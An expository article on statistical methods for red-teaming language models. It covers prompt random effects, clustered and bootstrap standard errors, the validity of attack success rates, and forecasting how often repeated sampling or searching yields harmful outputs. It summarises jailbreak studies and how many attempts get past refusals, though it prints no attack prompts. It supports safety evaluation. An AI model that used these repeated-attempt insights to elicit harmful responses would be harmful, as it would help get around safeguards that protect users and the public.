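They tried this on GPT-4o mini with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of test prompts. When the model always chose its most probable next word, it refused 98 of them. With random sampling and 50 responses per prompt, the best estimate was that only 94 prompts had a refusal probability above 95%. There was at least one prompt that the model almost never refused. For a list of forbidden requests, these figures are more useful than an average, because users can try again. If a prompt has a 5% chance of success on each try, someone who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance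 of succeeding at least once.

The method requires sending each prompt many times. With the prior that Longjohn and colleagues used, ten refusals in ten tries give a 69% probability that the true refusal rate is above 95%, and fifty in fifty give 98%. To reduce the number of responses needed, they tested a procedure that resends the prompt whose next response should reduce the uncertainty most. It reached a stable result sooner when they compared two models' answers on 80 everyday prompts, but it had no clear advantage on the refusals, where nearly all the prompts gave similar results.

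Estimating each prompt's success rate separately works badly for averages. Suppose a model refuses all 100 prompts on all 10 tries, for a total of 1,000 refusals. The same prior raises each prompt's estimated success rate from 0% to 4.5%. The average of these estimates, the attack success rate, is then also 4.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.4% to 5.7%. A hierarchical model would estimate each prompt's rate using data from the other 99 as well, and because those were also always refused, its estimate of the average would be close to zero. So although a fixed list of prompts justifies a narrower error bar, it isn't a reason to avoid partial pooling.

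### The replies to Clark

Psychologists made the case for fixed materials soon after Clark's paper on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Edward Wike and James Church objected in 1976 that researchers rarely draw their words at random, so a random-sampling model misdescribes what they did. They also complained that Clark's test makes real effects harder to detect. Jacob Cohen also argued the point about sampling in "Random means random", a note in the *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976).

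Treating hand-picked prompts as fixed doesn't make the results generalize to other prompts either. Anyone who follows Cohen's rule must limit their claims to the prompts tested, which few readers of a safety report would find satisfying.

The complaint about power is arithmetically correct, but it compares the chances of establishing two different claims. If the true difference between A and B is 3 points, the red team has about a 91% chance of a significant result when the claim covers only its own prompts and raters, and about a 28% chance when the claim covers new scenarios. The evidence for the broader claim is weaker whichever analysis is used, and the narrow analysis doesn't account for that.

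A better reply concerns the design of the experiment. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) argued in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that psychologists had misunderstood both the problem and Clark's solution, and that they should look at the details of a design before choosing a test. A researcher may match the nouns and verbs for length and frequency or, in other experiments, counterbalance the lists so that every word appears in every condition and an easy list favours neither condition. Sending the same prompts to both models has the same effect, which is why the prompt component dropped out of the variance of the 3-point difference.

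The interaction between model and prompt remains, however. *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, 2003) discusses this problem in counterbalanced designs where only some of the items show the effect, which is the normal case with language models. An analysis that ignores the sampling of prompts is still a correct test of whether A and B behave identically on every prompt. But nobody expects two different models to do that, so rejecting the hypothesis is little help in judging which is safer on new prompts.

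Raaijmakers and colleagues also criticized a popular shortcut. Psycholinguists ran one analysis that treated only the participants as a sample and another that treated only the words as a sample, and reported an effect if both were significant. Clark had already pointed out that separate analyses don't solve the problem, as R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* notes. Raaijmakers and colleagues showed that the shortcut is biased towards finding effects.

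The running example shows why. With its variance components taken as known, a difference between A and B must exceed 4.3 points to be significant for new scenarios with the same raters, 3.3 points for new raters with the same prompts, and 5.1 points for new scenarios and new raters together. A difference of 4.7 points would therefore pass both separate tests but fail the combined one.

### Standard errors from a formula

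Evan Miller of Anthropic accepts the sampling argument completely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines that the questions in a test come from an infinite, unseen "super-population", and then needs nothing more complicated than a standard error. For n independent questions, this is the same standard error that NIST calculated for its simple average. When the questions come in related groups, he adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

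**clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs within groups of (score − mean) × (other score − mean)**

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they always succeed or fail together, each group counts as a single observation. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

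To compare two models on the same questions, Miller subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and applies these formulas to the differences. If the two models' scores vary equally, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

This works well on the running example. The red team would calculate the difference between A and B within each of the 20 scenarios and find the standard error of the mean difference. On average, this gives the same 2.2-point standard error for new scenarios, without estimating variance components or assuming that any effect is normally distributed. Miller's formula doesn't correct for a small number of groups, but this matters little with 20. The standard error is 2.5% too small, and the interval should extend 2.09 standard errors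 each way instead of 1.96.

A hierarchical model can still do things that the formula can't, such as estimate the success rate of a single prompt or predict how much precision another 50 scenarios would add. The formula also handles only one kind of grouping. All three raters label every scenario, so if they tend to judge model A more harshly, all 20 differences shift equally, and the clustered standard error doesn't account for that shift.

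### Resampling scenarios and raters

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the existing one, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. Drawing individual labels would repeat the naive error. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a version for crossed data. For a red-teaming table it goes like this:

1. Arrange the data with a row for each scenario and a column for each rater.
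2. Draw as many rows as there are in the table, with replacement.
3. Draw the columns separately in the same way.
4. Keep the labels where the chosen rows and columns meet, and recalculate the difference between A and B.
5. Repeat this many times and measure how much the difference varies.

Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for crossed data. Owen showed that the pigeonhole bootstrap usually overestimates the variance slightly on large tables, even when many cells are empty and some rows vary more than others. On the Netflix dataset of 100 million film ratings, the ordinary bootstrap would understate the variance due to differences between customers by a factor of about 646, and the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,200.

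*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the pigeonhole bootstrap to more than two crossed factors. On real data about customers and items in *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (2023), the pigeonhole bootstrap gave standard errors close to those from a model with crossed random effects. An analysis that ignored the crossing understated the variances of its coefficients by factors of 3 to 954.

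A red team with three raters can't rely on this, however. One resample in nine would contain the same rater three times, and on average the bootstrap would capture only two thirds of the variance that comes from the choice of raters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly resampling does when there are few groups to resample. One experiment used school maths problems made from templates, with the names and numbers changed. The other used coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 software projects. A 95% interval should contain the true score in 95% of repeated tests, and these are the actual shares:

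| Test | Intervals from resampling whole templates or projects |
|---|---|
| 100 maths problems from 20 templates | 93% |
| 100 maths problems from 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 coding tasks from 2 projects | 53% |
| 40 coding tasks from 1 project | 0% |

With a single project, every resample is the same, so the interval has no width.

Mixed models have the same difficulty in another form. If effects are normal, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from three levels runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. With five levels, it still runs from about a third to 8 times. This objection is sound, but it applies to any method used to draw conclusions about raters in general from three of them.

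The variance between groups can also be estimated from earlier data. Qiu used the share of variance between groups in earlier results to widen the simple intervals, which brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the maths problems and to 94% or 95% on the coding tasks. A Bayesian would do much the same with an informative prior, based for instance on how much raters differed in the laboratory's previous exercises. Qiu's correction did not work for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. With 10 templates, the intervals for that score contained the truth only 76% of the time. The correction may therefore fail for red teams that count a harmful goal as reached when any attempt works.

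A laboratory without earlier data can at least show how much the standard error depends on the assumed model-by-rater variance. In the running example, the standard error for new scenarios and new raters would be 2.3 points if the true variance were a quarter of the assumed value, and 3.6 points if it were four times the assumed value. Alternatively, the laboratory can treat the three raters as fixed and limit its claim to them.

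### Small tests and success rates near zero

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which an average of many independent observations is approximately normal. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators shouldn't use it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. Even with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

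The drop from 95% to 92.5% is an average over true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Red teams often measure success rates close to zero, where the problem is worse. If 2% of attacks truly succeed and the red team tries 100 independent ones, it has a 13% chance of seeing no successes. The normal formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Mostly for this reason, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 87% of the time.

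For independent prompts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend two easy replacements, either the Wilson interval (a 1927 formula that works well for rates near 0 and 1) or a Bayesian interval from a Beta posterior with a uniform prior. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, both intervals have an upper limit of about 7%. A laboratory that reported this limit would show how little 50 failed attacks establish. For comparing two models, intervals from Fisher's exact test have guaranteed coverage but are wider than necessary.

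The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian intervals, because in the main experiments the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also tested other distributions, for example ones where models usually do very well or very badly. The Bayesian coverage was generally still no worse than that of the normal intervals.

For grouped questions in small samples, only a Bayesian method had correct coverage; the ordinary and clustered formulas did not. The Bayesian method is a small hierarchical model, since it assumes that each group has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution. This evidence against the normal approximation therefore supports simple formulas when prompts are independent, and hierarchical models when prompts are few and come in families. Clustered standard errors are safest with many scenarios.

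### When the mixed model fails

Hierarchical models can be hard to estimate when repeated runs tend to all succeed or all fail. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compared two ways of giving language models feedback on code. Seven models attempted 36 tasks 13 times with each format, for 6,552 runs in total. Lamberti couldn't estimate a logistic mixed model, the obvious choice for analysing whether a run was correct, because in 81.9% of the combinations of task and format, a model was right on every run or wrong on every run. Rates of 0% and 100% are infinite on the logit scale.

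This makes estimation impossible only for a model that gives every task its own fixed effect. If task effects come from a normal distribution, that distribution keeps their estimates finite, but the data contain little information about its width. A prior for the width would probably have produced an answer, but the answer would have depended on the prior. A red team whose attack prompts nearly always fail would have the same problem.

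For each model, Lamberti's main analysis averaged the 13 runs of each task under each format and took the difference, which left 36 differences, one per task. If the format had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. A sign-flip permutation test therefore reverses their signs at random 100,000 times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The test doesn't assume that the effects are normally distributed. Averaging the runs first also keeps them from inflating the sample size, which mattered because one model's repeated runs were so alike that 468 pairs held about as much information as 38 independent ones.

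As a check, Lamberti also fitted mixed models that could handle the data, including a linear one for the probability of a correct run. Of the 89 linear fits, 42 were singular, meaning that the software estimated some variance as exactly zero or some correlation as exactly 1 or −1. Yet the mixed models chosen for the report led to the same decision as the permutation test in 80 of 89 comparisons. Six of the nine disagreements concerned Llama 3.1, which never succeeded in one condition and succeeded in 8.5% of runs in the other, on half of the tasks. Only the permutation test found a significant difference in these six, and Lamberti sensibly declined to call this strong evidence.

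Permutation tests also can't produce small p-values when there are few units. With six tasks, the p-value can't fall below 0.031 however large the effect, and with three raters it can't fall below 0.25.

Lamberti reported two estimands where one alone could mislead. For Claude Opus, the new format increased the tokens (units of text) in a typical task by 6.9% but reduced the total over all tasks, because it saved tokens on the longest ones. A red team could likewise report both standard errors for the difference between A and B, which are 0.9 points if the claim covers only the prompts and raters in the test and 2.2 points if it extends to new scenarios. This wouldn't settle whether the prompts are "really" fixed or random, but readers could use the standard error that matches their question.

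### Maximal and parsimonious models

Analysts who fit a mixed model must decide how many random terms to include. In 2013, Dale Barr and three colleagues advised psychologists to include every random effect that the design allows, including interactions. Their simulations showed that the common practice of giving each participant and each item only a random intercept, meaning one overall shift up or down, can produce a very large number of false positives. Douglas Bates, who leads development of the most popular software for these models, replied with colleagues in 2015 that these maximal models often contain more parameters than the data can determine. They recommended removing the terms that the data don't support.

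The number of parameters grows quickly with the number of models tested. If a red team tests 4 models and lets each prompt have a different effect on each, with any pattern of correlations, the prompts alone require 4 variances and 6 correlations. With 10 models, the total is 55. The equation for the running example needs only 2 parameters, one variance for prompts and one for the interaction between model and prompt, because it assumes that the interaction variance is the same for every model.

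The choice of random effects can overturn a result. Frossard and Renaud describe a study that linked women's preferences for make-up to their hormone levels. The researchers retracted it solely because they had used random intercepts where the data required a more complex structure, which seriously changed the significance of their main finding. In Frossard and Renaud's own simulations, structures that were too simple or too complex gave unreliable results, even with only three experimental factors. The most reliable structure was their own, which extends the traditional analysis of variance for repeated measurements and takes a similar approach to the equation above.

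Lamberti's 42 singular fits all kept a random effect for how much the feedback format mattered on each task, as Barr and colleagues advise. In 28 of them, the software estimated the correlation between that effect and the task's overall difficulty as exactly 1 or −1, the kind of overfitting that worried Bates and colleagues. But the estimated effect of the format was still usable, and a separate method without random effects led to the same decision in every one of these cases.

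For red-teaming, it seems best to drop correlations first and keep the interactions that affect the comparison, such as model-by-scenario and model-by-prompt. Dropping those interactions in response to a software warning would bring back the false positives.

### When pooling hides a dangerous category

Partial pooling can also do harm when the fit succeeds, and nothing in the output will look wrong. Suppose Model A fails on half of the responses in one unusually dangerous scenario of the 20, against 12% overall, but the red team wrote only 2 prompts for that scenario instead of 10. With the variance components from the running example, the weight on the scenario's own data is 0.32, and the pooled estimate is 24%, which a reader might overlook. Laboratories may well have the fewest prompts for scenarios that require rare expertise, and those could be the ones that matter most.

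The pooled 95% interval runs from about 9% to 39%, so even its upper end is below the rate the red team saw. The model gives a scenario this bad a very low probability because it assumes normally distributed scenario effects and estimates their spread mostly from ordinary scenarios.

One argument for pooling is that raw rates tend to exaggerate the worst scenario. If all 20 scenarios had the same true rate of 12%, with 10 prompts each, the highest observed rate would be roughly 24% by chance alone. Pooling corrects for this, and its estimates are closer to the truth on average across the scenarios. In safety work, however, an exaggerated rate leads to some unnecessary testing, while an understated one may lead to the release of an unsafe model.

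The analyst can reduce the harm in several ways. If the red team knows beforehand that weapons scenarios differ from the rest, those scenarios aren't exchangeable with the others and should have their own mean. A distribution with heavier tails than the normal pulls extreme scenarios less strongly towards the mean. Similarly, if a laboratory treats models as fixed, its estimate for an unusually unsafe model won't be pulled towards those of safer competitors. With any statistical model, the report should print the raw counts beside the pooled estimates so that readers can see where they differ. The red team can also use these differences to decide where to work next. In this example, 8 more prompts for the dangerous scenario would raise the weight on its own data from 0.32 to 0.70.

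## The case for defining the attack success rate first

Analysts who argue about random effects and standard errors assume that the two attack success rates they compare measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published rates often don't. Some pairs of rates estimate different quantities, and others estimate the intended quantity badly. A standard error can't reveal either problem, because it measures only how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated the test.

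Suppose a second red team tests model B from the running example and counts a prompt as successful if any of five tries works. B fails on 9% of single tries. If the prompts' success rates follow a Beta distribution with the variance from the running example, B fails at least once in five tries on about 20% of the prompts. A reader who compared this 20% with model A's single-try rate of 12% would wrongly conclude that A is safer. A mixed model fitted to these results would still estimate the wrong difference, even if it computed the interval carefully.

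Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make that comparison valid.

### The probabilistic threat model

In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants and is able to do. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic version with three parts:

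| Part | What it specifies | A possible choice for models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Which responses to a request count as undesirable | The response gives real help with the harmful aim |
| Distribution of goals | Which harmful requests matter, and how much weight each one has | Requests for help with fraud, in the proportions that users send them |
| Conditions | The attacker's access, information and resources | No access to the model's internals, five tries per request |

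A goal is a harmful request before the attacker rewords or disguises it, so it corresponds roughly to a scenario in the running example. The red team also needs a rule for turning several attempts at one goal into a single result. With these choices made, the attack success rate has a definite estimand. For a single attempt, it is:

**attack success probability = P(the response to a randomly drawn goal meets the success criterion)**

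In an actual test, the prompts are only a stand-in for the distribution of goals, and the judge approximates the success criterion.

People on both sides of the dispute about random effects could use this framework. A laboratory that cares about only 200 requests can specify a distribution that weights them equally. One that makes a broader claim has to describe a broader distribution, which is harder because few red teams know what attackers will ask for.

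Chouldechova and colleagues then set two requirements that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison of rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing, so that a difference between them would support the claim. Measurement validity means that the reported rates estimate them accurately.

### Conceptual coherence

Their main example of incoherence comes from Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that their new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established attack. Huang's team had collected 392 responses per request for the new attack and checked whether the most promising one was a success, but collected only one response per request for the established attack. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses have a 98% chance of including at least one success.

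Comparing the two attacks at equal computation would also be coherent, and the new one might still do better, because the established attack does a lot of computation before it produces its one response. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that equal numbers of responses need not mean equal computation. But the result would be a claim about success for a given amount of computation, and the conditions would have to include that amount.

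Another example is the baseline in a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 attacks on eight models. Each attack got about 50 tries per request, but the baseline was the success rate of the unmodified requests with one try each. On Llama 2 7B, an older model, the baseline was 31% and the best attack reached 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each, with the randomness of the output set high, 83% succeeded at least once. Most attacks other than the best one had scored below 60% on this model.

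The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so they don't show that the best attack is useless. The choice of judge can change the measured success rate a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 other unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counted at least one success for all 50 requests, but a language model that scored the content did so for only half. Still, anyone who credits an attack with a high success rate over 50 tries should first find out what rate 50 tries achieve without it.

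The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack beat another by 32 percentage points on the model Vicuna under the original settings, but lost by 50 points when they limited both to five responses per request. They also changed how the first attack organised its search, so the limit on responses may explain only part of the reversal.

Selection can inflate a rate even when every attack gets one try per request. Some researchers test many attack templates and report the success rate of the best one. That rate is probably too high, for the same reason that the worst of 20 scenarios tends to look worse than it is. Retesting that template on new requests would remove this bias. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the original and retested rates are estimates of different quantities, although researchers have used "attack success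 rate" for both.

Comparisons between kinds of harm are also risky. If a model fails on 30% of requests about adult content and 10% of requests about crime, the test's requests about adult content may just be better at causing failures. The comparison would be coherent if both sets reflected what users of a deployed system ask, but it would then measure how often the system fails in use, not whether it is inherently weaker in one area.

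### Prompts that broke no policy

A coherent comparison can still rest on bad measurements. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Depending on the model, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, and in some categories the rate reached 80% to 94%. These rates could mean that the models were very unsafe or that the requests were not very harmful.

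Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that no company would reasonably forbid, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They compared each of the ten requests in the political category with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Several of the borderline requests asked whether the model *could* do something, such as generate campaign materials, and a model that answers "yes" hasn't generated any. Chu and colleagues had cited a success rate above 80% in this category as evidence that attacks get around OpenAI's ban on political activities.

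The detailed count covers only ten requests and depends on one team's reading of a policy, but it is enough to undermine the conclusion about political activities. It also casts doubt on the 83% from resampling, because that experiment used the same 160 requests. Some of those successes were probably harmless answers to harmless questions. The figure is still a fair baseline for attacks tested on the same requests, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the model was.

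A random effect for prompts wouldn't have solved this problem, because the statistical model would have treated the harmless requests as prompts that succeed unusually often and included them in both the average and the variance. Someone has to compare the requests with the success criterion before the test. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this, as well as reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack, since a judge that errs more on one model can make the models' success rates appear to differ when they don't.

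### Repeated attempts and the spread between prompts

Even a well-defined average for single attempts leaves out what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

**P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K**

It is tempting to insert the average success rate for p, but this is correct only if every prompt has the same rate. The next table shows three sets of prompts with an average success rate of 1%, and the share of prompts that succeed at least once:

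| Success rates of the prompts | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has p = 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| p follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| One prompt in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the middle row, half of the prompts succeed less than once in 10,000 tries, while a few succeed often. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive an exact formula for this case. It is equivalent to multiplying one fraction for each try:

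**P(no success in K tries) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + K − 1)/(α + β + K − 1)**

For Beta(0.1, 9.9), the first fractions are 9.9/10, 10.9/11 and 11.9/12. They get closer to 1 because each failure makes it more likely that the prompt is a hard one. After 99 failures, the chance of success on the next try is 0.09%, compared with 1% on the first.

For a given average success rate, the chance of at least one success is highest when all prompts have the same rate. Using the average in the formula therefore overstates the risk from repeated attempts, by a factor of three at 100 attempts in this example.

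Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of the spread in Llama 2 models. They sent 100 harmful requests under 49 settings for the randomness of the output, trying each request 49 times under each setting. The single-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, where the output is most random, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, while others that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success.

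Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how far repetition can go. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no attack applied, to five small open models. These are the shares of requests that produced at least one harmful response:

| Model | One response, always choosing the likeliest next word | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
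| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but this reversed after about 1,000 samples. The final column depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests as successes through these errors alone. If the judge makes such errors about equally often on every model, they can account for no more than the 17.9% seen for Olmo, so most of the successes for the Llama and Qwen models were probably real. For Phi-4 and Olmo, the errors could account for most or all of the successes.

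Hierarchical models are useful here because they estimate the spread between prompts as well as the average, but to estimate the spread, the red team has to send each prompt several times. With one try per prompt, all three rows of the earlier table would give successes on about 1% of the prompts, and no statistical model could distinguish them. The design with 1,000 prompts and one response each therefore gives a precise average for new prompts but no information about repeated attempts on the same prompt.

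The risk over very many attempts depends on the prompts with success rates close to zero, so estimating the spread isn't enough either. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that success grows with the number of attempts as a power law only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates has a particular shape near zero. A test with a few attempts per prompt tells us almost nothing about that shape, because a prompt with a success rate of one in 10,000 and a prompt that can never succeed will both almost certainly show no successes.

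To see how much this matters, compare Beta(0.1, 9.9) with a distribution in which half of the prompts can never succeed and the other half follow Beta(0.23, 11.27):

| Tries per prompt | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Half of the prompts never succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 7% | 7% |
| 100 | 22% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 69% | 46% |

If a red team tried 200 prompts 100 times each, the expected shares of successful prompts under the two distributions would differ by 1 percentage point, less than the standard error of about 3 points. At a million tries per prompt, the expected shares would differ greatly. With unlimited tries, every prompt eventually succeeds under the first distribution, but only half do under the second. Feng and colleagues describe a variant of their model that includes prompts that never succeed. Like their original model, a GLMM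 cannot represent such prompts, because its normal distribution on the logit scale gives every prompt some chance of success.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Forecasts over a shorter range have done well. Feng and colleagues tried 159 harmful requests 100 times each, with three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges, and predicted how many requests would succeed within 1,000 tries. A simple method, which inserts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^K, had an average error of 12.0 percentage points, mostly because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. Feng and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to all the requests together, which is a form of partial pooling, and combined it with the observed success rate at 100 tries. Their average error was 1.7 points. In one case, the simple method predicted 77%, theirs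 predicted 89%, and the true figure was 93%.

This is good evidence that a Beta distribution works when the number of tries increases tenfold, but much weaker evidence that it works for a millionfold increase. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use a similar model in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* and acknowledge its limits. They checked their predictions against 10,000 real attempts per problem, so they could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000. They also note that if the true distribution isn't a Beta, the prediction may not converge to the truth even with more data.

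Kazdan and colleagues mainly criticize an older method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts. The points used to fit the line come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and the line sometimes predicts success rates above 100%. They also suggest spending more attempts on the problems that have succeeded least often, since those determine the result over many attempts. Their method and Feng and colleagues' method both assume that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal would break this assumption and would probably succeed sooner than predicted.

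A deployed model receives mostly new prompts, so a developer may want to forecast the worst prompt among many that nobody has tried yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this at Anthropic in four steps:

1. Draw a few hundred prompts from some source and estimate each one's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
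3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among, say, 90,000 prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. The method therefore needs assumptions only about the tail, not about ordinary prompts. It assumes that the tail has the Gumbel shape, one of the three, and that ten prompts are enough to locate it.

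Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk of the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal distribution fitted to all of the prompts. This improvement is valuable because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. These figures are for the probability that a model produces an exact sentence, which is usually tiny. In a smaller test that looked for useful instructions in any wording, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

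These forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, and the new prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach or users whose requests change.

A developer with access to a model's internals can avoid some of the extrapolation. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful responses more often, then sample from the copy and correct for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a success. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have a 5% chance of including any harmful response. It requires no assumption about how success rates vary between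 prompts. However, Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) first define a distribution of prompts, as a probabilistic threat model requires. A program generates random strings of tokens, keeps the ones that come closest to triggering a bad behaviour, generates variations on them, and repeats the process. The estimated probability of the behaviour is the product of the shares kept at each stage and the share of the final set that shows the behaviour. If the program keeps the worst 10% twice, and 15% of the final set shows the behaviour, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.15, or 0.15%. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, and it worked on GPT-5.4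 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals.

Defining the distribution made the probability meaningful, but few users or attackers type random strings of tokens. Eshra and colleagues say that their results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. They tested for excessively long and repetitive output, so it isn't yet known how well the method works for harmful content.

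### Red-teaming as a search for existence proofs

Many red teams are looking for existence proofs, examples showing that a failure is possible, and have no use for a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this work from their criticism, and they quote Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before quantitative tests. On this view, a red team that finds one way to get dangerous instructions from a model has done its job, and calculating what percentage of its other attempts failed would waste time.

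If a laboratory claims that its safeguards block all requests for a certain kind of help, one confirmed counterexample refutes the claim. The prompts don't have to be representative or independent, and following up every promising lead works better than random sampling. One successful attack may also be enough reason to delay a release if the harm is severe and other people could repeat the attack.

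Even then, the red team needs two parts of the threat model. It needs a success criterion because the output must really be harmful, although people can check one response far more carefully than a judge can check thousands. It also needs to state the attack conditions, because an attack that requires access to the model's internals doesn't refute a claim about what the public can do through a chat window.

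A red team that finds no failures hasn't shown that the model is safe, because the team may have looked in the wrong places. Jones and colleagues note that searches can miss failures in this way, and that they can also find failures too rare to matter in practice. Rarity is less reassuring when attackers are searching too, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

Testing a repair also requires repeated attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of tries, and the developer changes the model and tries the attack one more time. Even if the change did nothing, the attack has a 90% chance of failing. If the attack still worked as well as before, the developer would need 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

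A list of successes also cannot show which of two models is safer. A red team that finds 12 working attacks on model A and 9 on model B may have spent longer on A or known its weaknesses better. To compare the models, the team would also need records of its failed attempts and the effort it spent on each model, which many teams that search for examples have no reason to keep.

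## Whether results carry over to unseen prompts

A red team that has defined its success rate and calculated an interval still has to decide which prompts outside the test the interval covers. "Unseen prompts" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own exchangeability assumption:

| Target | What has to be exchangeable | What usually gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A new prompt for an old scenario | Tested and untested prompts with the same harmful aim | The team kept the prompts that worked |
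| A new scenario | Harmful aims inside and outside the test | The team chose aims that were familiar or easy to write for |
| A new attacker who adapts to the model | Attackers, each with all of their prompts | Most tests have one red team |
| Another way of using the model | Settings, such as a chat window with or without web search | Most tests use one setting |

Success rates are harder to predict for new scenarios than for new prompts in old scenarios. Suppose the red team in the running example wants to forecast how often ten further prompts will succeed against model A. The forecast error has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points if the prompts belong to one of the 20 old scenarios and about 11 points if they belong to a new one. The true difference between the models also varies across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so even if B is 3 points safer on average,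 A would be safer in about 35% of new scenarios.

Neither calculation covers an attacker who adapts, because someone who chooses each prompt after reading the last refusal isn't drawing prompts from a fixed distribution. The attackers themselves might still be exchangeable. If so, a laboratory could give several independent teams the same access and the same number of hours, treat each team's result as one observation, and estimate how well another team would do.

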